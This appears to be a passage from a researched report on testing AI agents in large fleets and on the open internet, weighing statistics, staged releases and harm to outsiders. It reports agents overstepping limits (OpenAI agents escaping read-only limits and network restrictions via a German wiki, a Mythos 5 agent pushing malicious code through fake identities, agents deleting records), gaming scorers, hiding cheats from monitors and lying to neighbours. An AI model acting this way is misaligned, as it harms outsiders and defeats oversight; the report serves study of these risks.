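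Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as "a largely stable democratic society with zero crime". Voting was one-sided, with 98% of votes in favour of whatever was proposed. The town also had the most confirmed deception. Agents who still had credits told their neighbours that they had run out and needed a gift. Anyone who counted only violence, theft and arson would have missed this deception and judged the town perfectly safe.

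The mixed town tested how agents affect one another. Agents using Grok broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions there, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Claude agents went from no crimes to three in 8,168 actions, and a single agent committed all three. Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe habits from its neighbours, but three actions are weak evidence for that. The Grok agents changed much more, and for the better, though only three of them lived in the mixed town.

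Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found the broad outcomes consistent, but report figures from only one run of each. They used cheaper versions of the models and make no causal claims. The towns were also unusually lawless. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) points out that agents could report crimes to the police but that the reports had no effect. It adds that one party controlled every agent in the simulation, whereas many real tasks involve agents from several organisations.

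The agents could read live news and weather and search the internet, but the victims of their crimes were other simulated agents. The experiment is therefore good evidence for running longer tests with more agents. It is much weaker evidence for letting agents act on real systems, because sealed tests can also run for a long time with many agents.

### Beta versions, staged releases and drug trials

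Some mass releases are much more cautious than others. In a public beta, a company gives an unfinished program to anyone willing to try it and collects their complaints. In a staged release, it might send an update to 1% of users, compare their crash rate with everyone else's, and widen the release only if nothing goes wrong. Drug trials also widen in phases, from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds and then thousands of patients. Companies and regulators keep looking for side effects after a drug goes on sale.

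The 3/*n* rule helps explain why it makes sense to widen a release in steps. After a clean stage of *n* runs, a stage ten times as large could produce up to about 30 failures, whatever *n* is. A developer who goes straight from 300 clean runs to 300,000 could face 3,000 failures.

Agents fit this model badly in several ways, beginning with consent. People who install a beta version or enter a drug trial accept a risk, and most of the harm falls on them. An agent's user may also accept the risk, but the people who receive its messages have not agreed to it. In 2026, agents interfered with a German wiki and, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, with a real software project. Nobody had asked the people behind either one. *Agents of Chaos* describes a smaller case, in which an agent posted an account of its first week on Moltbook and named six researchers without their consent.

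Harm from an agent can also be difficult to undo. A software company can usually withdraw a faulty update and restore the old version, but it can't take back an email an agent has sent. Naihin and colleagues focused on irreversible harm for this reason, though they conceded that the most valuable tasks generally require some irreversible step. A test that allowed only reversible actions would therefore leave out much of what customers want agents to do.

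A useful test also needs reliable records. The developer can log every command, but the log may not show what happened to outsiders, and the agent's own account may be wrong. Reports from the public help find problems but don't reliably measure how common those problems are. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, notes that official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs.

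Judging the agents' conduct was hard even in the simulated towns, which had far better records than the internet does. An AI model searched the logs and flagged 81 possible deceptions, which the researchers checked against the town's records of credits, votes and actions. They confirmed 50, including 11 that were part of the agents' own declared experiments. They rejected 14, some of which were truthful reports of real thefts, and had no way to check the other 17. On the open internet, where no one has a complete record of who owns what, many more cases would probably remain unresolved.

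The 3/*n* rule also assumes that runs are independent. Patients' reactions to a painkiller normally are, but agents can influence one another. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules that the researcher could secretly edit, and the agent then shared the rules with another agent unprompted. Runs that succeed or fail together count as one trial, as they do in a search for successes. If 3,000 runs form ten such groups and none fails, the failure rate per group could still be as high as 26%. A simulated town likewise counts as one trial of a town, even if its agents take thousands of actions.

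Drug trials depend on every patient getting the same drug, whereas an agent can change during the test. OpenClaw agents can rewrite their own instructions, and Shapira and colleagues upgraded the software halfway through their study. Strictly speaking, a developer who replaces the model has to restart the count of clean runs. Attackers adapt as well. When the agent with the editable rules read harmful instructions in them, it refused about half the time. The researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, and eventually the agent complied in every case, although the model had not changed.

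Finally, agents may notice that they are being tested. If an agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean runs show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and its failure rate in such situations could still be one in 100. This is among the best reasons for live testing, since ordinary use should contain fewer signs of a test. However, real tools aren't enough to stop agents suspecting one. Doug and Mira had real email accounts, and both still wondered whether a suspicious message was a test.

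### Releasing in stages, with rules for stopping

A developer can meet some of these objections by releasing the agent in stages and deciding beforehand what will make her stop. Suppose her agent has had 3,000 clean runs, its true failure rate is one in 1,000, and she plans another 30,000 runs. If she launches them all at once, about 30 will fail. If she launches 1,000 at a time, checks each batch and stops for good after any batch with a failure, she can expect about 1.6 failures. If each batch takes a day, though, an agent with no faults will need a month to complete the 30,000 runs.

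This works only if she notices failures quickly. If she discovers the harm ten batches later, she can expect about ten more failures in the meantime. The rule also doesn't prevent the first failure, so it is a poor safeguard against failures that would be disastrous even once.

To try to stop harmful actions before they happened, Naihin and colleagues used a language model as a monitor that scored the safety of each proposed action from 0 to 100. If the score fell below a threshold, the monitor stopped the test. It also ranked and logged suspicious behaviour for people to examine. The researchers tested the monitor on 1,965 recorded outputs from AutoGPT, an early agent, after replacing 30% of them with unsafe or irrelevant ones they had written themselves. The monitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct.

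Those figures imply that the monitor also stopped about 9% of the harmless outputs. This mattered little when three outputs in ten were bad. If only one in 1,000 were bad, the same monitor would raise more than 90 false alarms for every correct one. The monitor ran on GPT-3.5, which is very old, and a current model should do better. But the researchers had written only 57 different bad outputs, so even the 98.3% may not apply to the variety of things that go wrong on the internet.

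Evidence from the simulated towns is mixed on whether a developer could stop in time. Akkil and colleagues report that the towns' crime counts diverged within the first week and that the outcomes were essentially fixed by then. They think developers could use early signs to predict trouble. Emergence AI is more pessimistic, warning in an essay that groups of agents can reach sudden tipping points, which may make monitoring and intervening too slow. How often the developer checks would matter a great deal, because someone who reviewed the Grok town weekly would have found no agents left at the first review.

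A staged release can limit what agents are allowed to do as well as how many run. Akkil and colleagues recommend checks outside the model that block an action unless certain conditions hold, whatever the agent's reasoning. A developer could start with agents that only read public pages, then let them write to test accounts, and much later let them message real people. This would reduce the harm from early failures, but it would also delay the encounters with strangers that are a main reason for testing live.

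Naihin and colleagues worried that safer tests could lead to more harm overall, because developers would run more of them. If a monitor cuts the failure rate to a tenth and the developer responds by running 100 times as many tests, the number of failures rises tenfold. They advised developers to proceed slowly. They intended their method for models that had already been through some scrutiny under human supervision, and said that new models, especially the most advanced ones, needed more extensive and careful testing. Many of the largest fleets don't meet that condition, because developers launch them while they are still training a model or finding out what it can do.

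## The case against: harm to people who never agreed to the test

Critics' main objection is that a developer who launches many agents in a live environment keeps whatever the successful runs produce, while part of the harm from the failures can fall on strangers. These strangers get nothing from the successes and may never find out who launched the agents.

### A run that gains $3 and loses $7

Suppose a run costs the developer $5 and brings her an expected $8 of value, so she gains $3 on average. The run also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100,000 of harm to outsiders, which is an expected harm of $10. When that harm is included, each run loses $7 on average (8 − 5 − 10). The developer will still launch it if nobody makes her pay for the harm. Economists call such a cost an externality, and factory smoke is the usual example.

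A larger fleet increases the loss without making it much easier to notice. On average, 1,000 of these runs earn the developer $3,000 and cost outsiders $10,000. But there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 does any harm, in which case the developer could honestly report a clean record. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 clean runs show only that the chance of harm per run is probably below 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the expected harm would be $300 per run. The runs would break even overall if the chance of harm were 3 in 100,000, and the developer would need about 100,000 clean runs to be confident that it was no higher.

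The developer also has little reason to pay for precautions. Say a safeguard costs $1 per run and prevents nine harms in ten.

| Per run | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain | $3 | $2 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $10 | $1 |
| Overall result | −$7 | +$1 |

The safeguard makes the runs worthwhile overall but cuts the developer's profit by a third. A careful developer might buy it anyway, but would then compete with others who don't.

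Supporters can answer that outsiders share in the gains. A proof or a repaired security flaw helps many people who paid nothing for it, and the $8 figure excludes their benefit. If each run also brought outsiders more than $7 of benefit, the fleet would be worth launching even without the safeguard. Some fleets may well meet that threshold. But an agent can search for a proof in a sandbox, so the value of proofs doesn't justify live access. Averaging also offsets one person's losses with another's gains, although a new theorem does nothing for someone who has to clean up a defaced website.

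### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents turned a small German website into a message board. Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reconstructed what happened from the site's public edit history. They published their findings on September 4 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

According to the researchers, the agents were working on timed web-lookup tasks, usually with five questions each. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes when it could search the web but did not know what would come next. It had little more than a minute for a later question. An agent that could get the answer from another agent would have a large advantage. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI was training the agents or testing them.

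OpenAI had set up the task to be read-only, but the agents got round this limit. On May 11 they tried to edit a public wiki, and on May 24 they succeeded on a different one, DseWiki, a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. At first the agents posted lists of useful links.

According to a timeline by the programmer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, a moderator noticed the posts and removed them on June 2. But activity jumped on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They began using the wiki to write to one another directly, ask for answers and pool their results, which this report counts as cheating.

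The moderator kept deleting pages in alphabetical order. On June 19 an agent noticed the pattern and created a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ so that it would survive longer. The next day an agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked.

The researchers found about 18,000 posts. Agents signed them with some 3,700 names, according to the technology site Ars Technica in *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. One agent could use several names, so this is not a count of agents. Some posts discussed impersonating the moderators, and some agents looked for security flaws in the wiki. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called this a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disagreed, according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German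 website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21. On June 22 the agents stopped, after editing on 26 of the previous 30 days. Thirty-three OpenAI-linked addresses visited on June 26 alone. The agents returned only on July 1 and 2. The researchers infer that OpenAI discovered the message board and stopped the agents. The timing fits, but the job might also have been due to end on June 22, and only OpenAI's internal records could show which happened.

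### Eleven weeks before anyone outside knew

The outside researchers made the incident public nearly eleven weeks after the first OpenAI-linked visit. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely at what its agents were doing, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted.

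OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said the German activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in its report on that breach. The outside researchers also think two separate groups of agents were probably involved. That explains why the breach report left out the wiki, but not why OpenAI published nothing else about it.

OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters story appeared. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company publicly called it a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had not followed its developers' intentions. OpenAI compared the incident to others it had already disclosed and said the industry had no standard for reporting them. It promised a reporting framework within weeks but did not say when it had learned of the wiki. The European Commission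 confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when. US law did not require a report. Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face breach and that the company had refused to answer.

Willison could not see why OpenAI would try to cover up an incident when the evidence was on public websites. But public evidence can go unnoticed, and although the posts had been up since May, the researchers didn't find them until late August, when they went looking for stray agents. Whatever OpenAI's motives, its silence meant that owners of other affected sites had no reason to check their records.

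### Other websites, with weaker evidence

Within hours of publication, a German AI researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, was finding more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how he gave the published data to his own agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Other volunteers joined in, and the totals differed. One investigator found at least 10 further sites, a volunteer group counted 14, another researcher counted 18 and Von Arx's group counted 23. These lists overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

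Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, examined findings from six investigators or groups. They could not verify every claim, but everyone they spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than ten sites. These included wikis about puzzle games, the personal pages of two Polish technology workers and a hobby site about text-editing software. Agents also made nearly 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008.

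The software developer Kenneth DeGraff describes agents that searched the web for access keys people had carelessly left in public, then used them to get data from an FBI website of crime statistics (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The statistics were already public, and the researchers stressed that no agent had broken into a private FBI database. Agents also requested a single news address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, writing their crime-data queries and one person's access key into a log that anyone could read.

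Attribution is much firmer for the German wiki than for the other sites. About half of the names there suggested a link to OpenAI, and 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Neither fact would be enough by itself, because anyone can sign a post "OpenAIResearcher" and Azure has many other customers. The visits from OpenAI addresses strengthened the case, and the company's acknowledgement confirmed it.

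For the other sites, investigators relied mostly on matching text, similar names and questions on the same obscure subjects, such as cancer rates in Iowa. A long string of identical characters on two websites in the same week is good evidence that the same agents used both, but a similar username is much weaker evidence. According to Axios, most of the finds were only a handful of posts, and volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI's agents probably used more than ten other sites, but the evidence for any particular site may be poor.

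OpenAI did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the number of sites. It said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That could be true even if all 23 sites on the longest list were genuine, because posting links on a chemistry wiki is far less serious than breaking into a company. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

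### The UK AI Security Institute's test

OpenAI had at least tried to stop its agents from writing to the web. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents open internet access. One agent tried to get malicious code into real software by deceiving the person in charge of it.

The agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted to measure what a skilled attacker could do with each model, so it left internet access open and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks. The institute launched 122 runs with seven models.

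One agent, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, looked up the maintainers of an open-source project and submitted malicious code to it. The agent opened accounts for several invented people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

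The agent also sent other people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. One member of the public was suspicious enough to open the code in an isolated environment. An agent left public notes for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. On July 28, three days after the earliest of these actions, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended every run within an hour.

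AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 combined runs, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, so they may not be safe either. The 21% is also uncertain, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent.

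AISI accepts part of the blame. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution. That mistake doesn't explain everything, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, puts more weight on the human decisions. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks the problem goes deeper, because models from several companies have done similar things even though the companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

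In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had known that its targets were real. It returned to the question in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), which summarises experiments on why the model ignored the limits of its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation, watched what the model did and asked it questions about what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

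An agent's statement that "this is only a simulation" is therefore a poor excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful conduct as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. However, the targets in these experiments were simulated, so the results can't show exactly how the model would treat a real maintainer under the same conditions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same nine runs and agrees that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic and AISI disagree on why newer models behaved better in replays, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake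 Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised the test. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

The case is better evidence about the risks of live access than about the risks of running many agents. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. If each Mythos 5 run has a 21% chance of going out of bounds, ten independent runs have a 90% chance of at least one such failure, so a very small fleet would have been enough. In a closed network, the same agent could have written the same malicious code, but no maintainer would have received it.

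### Six kinds of harm

Anthropic's own tests did more damage than AISI's. In a separate assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which agents got into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The company had told the agents they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. One agent attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The agent then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

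Together with the wiki and the AISI test, these incidents cover six kinds of harm.

| Harm | Example | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Agents in Anthropic's tests entered real companies' systems | Deleted records, access to a database |
| Defacement | OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages | About 18,000 posts |
| Overload | Agents repeatedly requested one Vanderbilt address | No reported outage |
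| Exposed data | Agents wrote a person's access key into a public log | The key gave access to public statistics |
| Deception | An agent pressed a maintainer through fake accounts | The maintainer refused the code |
| Clean-up work | Site operators and AISI removed what agents had left | Hours of work on DseWiki alone |

One incident can cause several of these harms at once. The German wiki was defaced, and its operator had to clean it up. Overload has the least evidence as a harm to outsiders. If agents made 50,000 requests to the Vanderbilt address over a month, that would be little more than one a minute, which a university's server should handle easily, though the same requests could overload it if they all came at once. In early July, OpenAI's agents overloaded one of the company's own servers and brought it down.

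Some of these harms are also easier to undo than others. A wiki keeps old versions of its pages, so a patient moderator can restore them. The owner of a publicly exposed access key has to replace it, and nobody can recall copies of downloaded user data. Deception may also do lasting damage, because open-source projects depend on accepting code from strangers, and maintainers will find that harder if some of those strangers are agents with invented life stories.

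AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its test, which is fair if harm means stolen data or damaged machines. But that finding leaves out the maintainer's time, the messages other people received, and the work AISI did with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove the agent's accounts and files. Developers who count only successful attacks will tend to underestimate the burden on outsiders.

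Still, many of these costs were small. Leitner said that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. If that was 40 hours at $50 an hour, the cleanup would have cost $2,000, or about 11 cents per post. Satter and Seetharaman describe the activity on the other sites as closer to spam than to hacking. It would be hard to show from the wikis alone that the total cost exceeded the value of OpenAI's research. The argument from cost depends mainly on rare, expensive failures like those in Anthropic's tests.

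Nobody knows how rare those are. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet. It found three of the four incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The true rate among agents with internet access is probably higher, because many of the 141,000 runs may have had none. In AISI's test, one run in 12 went out of bounds, though none caused a large loss. The 1 in 10,000 in the worked example falls between these figures, but neither measures the chance of $100,000 in damage. Both rates also come from security exercises, where the agents' task was to attack something, so they are weak evidence about agents that book flights or write reports.

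### Consent and compensation

Some critics would object even if the test's benefits outweighed its harms, because the outsiders affected never agreed to take part. Supporters can reply that a public wiki invites strangers to edit it, and that everybody online puts up with automated traffic. That is a reasonable defence of an agent that reads a page or even corrects a spelling mistake, but not of agents that keep posting after a moderator has repeatedly deleted their pages, because the deletions show that the pages are unwelcome.

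Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, favours clearer rules on who must pay when tests go wrong. He wants people to answer for the agents they create and put to work. Leitner also thinks responsibility lies with the people and organisations behind the agents. If the developer in the worked example had to pay for all the harm, her $3 gain would become a $7 loss. She would then have a strong reason to buy the $1 safeguard, which would leave her with a $1 gain.

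Liability only works this well if outsiders can notice the harm, find out whose agent caused it and prove what they lost. If they recover their losses in fewer than one case in nine, the developer makes more money without the safeguard, because the $1 she saves by leaving it out is more than the extra compensation she can expect to pay. The wiki incident suggests that such a low rate is quite possible. The operator could see thousands of strange posts but had no official word on who was behind them until September, and most owners of the other sites still don't know which company's agents had been there.

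## Whether the runs that score best are the ones worth keeping

Supporters weigh harm to outsiders against what the winning runs produce. That comparison makes sense only if the agents in those runs actually did the task. A developer usually knows only which runs got a passing score, and the agents may have cheated in some of those.

Suppose an operator launches 10,000 runs on a hard task. One run in 1,000 succeeds honestly, and one in 100 cheats in a way that the scorer misses. That gives 10 honest winners and 100 cheats, so a winner picked at random has only about a 9% chance of being honest. With 100,000 runs, there are 100 honest winners and 1,000 cheats, and the chance is the same. Launching more runs makes at least one honest success more likely, but it doesn't help the operator tell which winners are honest.

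If a share *h* of runs succeeds honestly and a share *c* cheats undetected, the honest share of the winners is *h*/(*h* + *c*). This doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, but it depends heavily on how hard the task is. If half of all runs succeed honestly and 1% cheat undetected, cheats make up only about 2% of the winners. But developers need large fleets mostly for hard tasks, where *h* is tiny. On those tasks *c* may also be higher, because agents that behave well on standard tasks sometimes start cheating on harder versions, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero's 2026 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

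More runs can make the result worse if the developer keeps only the top-scoring one. Suppose legitimate runs make a program up to six times as fast, while one run in 100 causes the timer to report a false fiftyfold speedup. The top score is then false about 10% of the time with ten runs, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500.

### How often agents cheat

Cheating rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

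| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are uncertain. Faisal puts the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models could easily change. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table. Gray Swan paid for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

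Gray Swan counts cheating whether or not an ordinary scorer would have missed it, so these percentages are not estimates of *c*. Its definition also covers agents that cross a boundary on the way to a goal. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and never reported it. Even the lowest rate could be a problem on a very hard task. If *h* is 0.1% and the scorer misses every cheat, a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs produces eight false winners for each real one.

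An audit at Cursor came closer to measuring the share of false winners. According to Rogero, the company used an AI model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a standard set of software problems. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as having found a known solution instead of working one out. Whether this matters depends on what the agent is being used for. A customer with a broken program may be happy that an agent looked up the fix, but a developer who is measuring the agent's skill has learned much less than the score suggests. OpenAI similarly says that in training, a shortcut can be exactly what a developer wants from an intelligent agent, and that it is hard to separate such shortcuts from unwanted ones.

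The UK AI Security Institute has the same difficulty with its tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests and warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the institute examined on cybersecurity tasks cheated and that most would not admit it when asked, so asking the agent isn't much help.

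It is also hard to know how many cheats go undetected. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants detectable shortcuts in ordinary command-line tasks so that software can identify the agents that take them. This method reliably measures how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but an agent may find others that nobody planted.

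### Training on the winners

If the developer only wants a faster program, an undetected cheat wastes her time or leaves her with a bad program. If she also trains the model on the winning runs, she rewards the cheat, and the next fleet is more likely to repeat it.

Suppose each round of training doubles the frequency of the kinds of runs the scorer accepts. After five rounds, honest successes have risen from 0.1% of runs to 3.2%, and undetected cheats have risen from 1% to 32%. The developer sees her success rate climb from 1.1% to 35.2% and may think training is going very well, although 10 of every 11 accepted runs are still cheats. Real training is much less regular. Cheating could also spread faster than honest skill, since one trick may work on many tasks.

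When OpenAI investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, it reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past runs. It concluded that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In most cases the agents had found answers on public websites or in a project's version history. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got access to the original through a weakness in the set-up and copied it exactly. The copy received a good score, and training reinforced what the agent had done.

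During one of these training runs, agents also increasingly probed parts of the computer system unrelated to their tasks, most often when the tools they needed were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says it can't ensure that every problem is solvable as intended when training is so large. Some agents tampered with their own output or message logs to hide cheating from the automatic scorer. OpenAI saw no case where this altered the logs that its scorers and monitors actually used, and little sign that agents were trying to fool human reviewers.

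Cheating may have risen because training rewarded it, and OpenAI identified individual cheats that earned rewards. But the agents also became more capable during training, so they might have found more ways to cheat even without those rewards. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to repeat the training with a scorer that caught the cheats.

Rogero reports that penalising every cheat a monitor finds reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Penalties can also favour the cheats that the monitor misses. In earlier experiments with a monitor that read the agents' reasoning, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to.

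Another remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that cheating is allowed. Anthropic had found that models that learned to cheat also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research, and inoculation prompting addresses this side effect. If the instructions permit cheating, a model that cheats is at least not learning to disobey. Rogero considers this more successful than some other remedies, though researchers don't fully understand why it works and have found gaps in it. A developer choosing between runs still faces the original problem, because a model that cheats with permission hasn't solved the task.

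### One hundred mathematics agents

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another without any training. Google DeepMind saw this when it gave 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean. Clark summarises the paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in *Import AI 472*. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, where the software placed every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and said that any attempt would earn zero credit.

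In the first 57 minutes the agents solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the scorer. Others learned of it from the library and from messages, and 27 minutes later the fleet had "solved" the remaining 34. As many as 34 of the 71 accepted results, or nearly half, were false. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each problem closed permanently after the first accepted submission. The fleet therefore could not go back and honestly solve any problem with a false result.

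By DeepMind's count, nine agents ignored the rule and used the flaw, and five more did so after hesitating or refusing. Another 24 objected to the cheating, and 62 never noticed it. Some agents that changed their minds had seen false proofs enter the library without consequences, and one decided that the threat in its instructions was "a bluff". Others gave up on honest proofs because cheating agents kept claiming the problems first.

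The objectors warned other agents, stopped work in protest and filed bug reports, some with suggested repairs. None of this ended the cheating, because the agents couldn't remove a false proof and nobody read their complaints during the run. Someone reading them might have stopped the run before most of the problems were gone.

The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would have removed the objections without preventing the cheating. This is only partly convincing, because without the library and the messages each agent would have had to find the flaw itself, and the objections prevented nothing in this case. Objections would be more useful if they alerted people who were ready to respond. The Next Web also reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was not a one-time accident.

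DeepMind's agents saw the cheat and its acceptance together, so their case can't show how much each mattered. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tried to separate the two in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit honest code and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat, which their instructions forbade. In terms of the winners example, *h* was zero, and every run that passed all the tests did so by cheating.

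When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Knowing what the scorer would accept also affected agents that had no cheat to copy. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when their instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence in their instructions.

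Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. A rejected cheat still contains working code, and Vaid suggests that agents may be copying the method as well as responding to the approval. A developer who lets runs share their work would therefore do better to remove rejected cheats from the record than to just label them.

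One exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Among the models that did cheat, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%).

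### Nine automated researchers

In an experiment at Anthropic, nine AI agents greatly outscored human researchers and found several unexpected ways to cheat. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents an open problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The team chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are.

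The score measures how much of the gap between the two models a method closes. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. Their best score was 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 within five days. They used about 800 hours of agent time, which cost roughly $18,000 in total. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents could invent new methods and submit answers to the scorer as often as they liked.

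Wen and colleagues had tried hard to prevent cheating. They removed the correct answers from the agents' sandboxes and kept the scorer on a separate server. The agents cheated in four ways nonetheless:

- They found accidental patterns in the data that gave away answers.
- They trained the same method repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They extracted some of the correct answers from the scorer.
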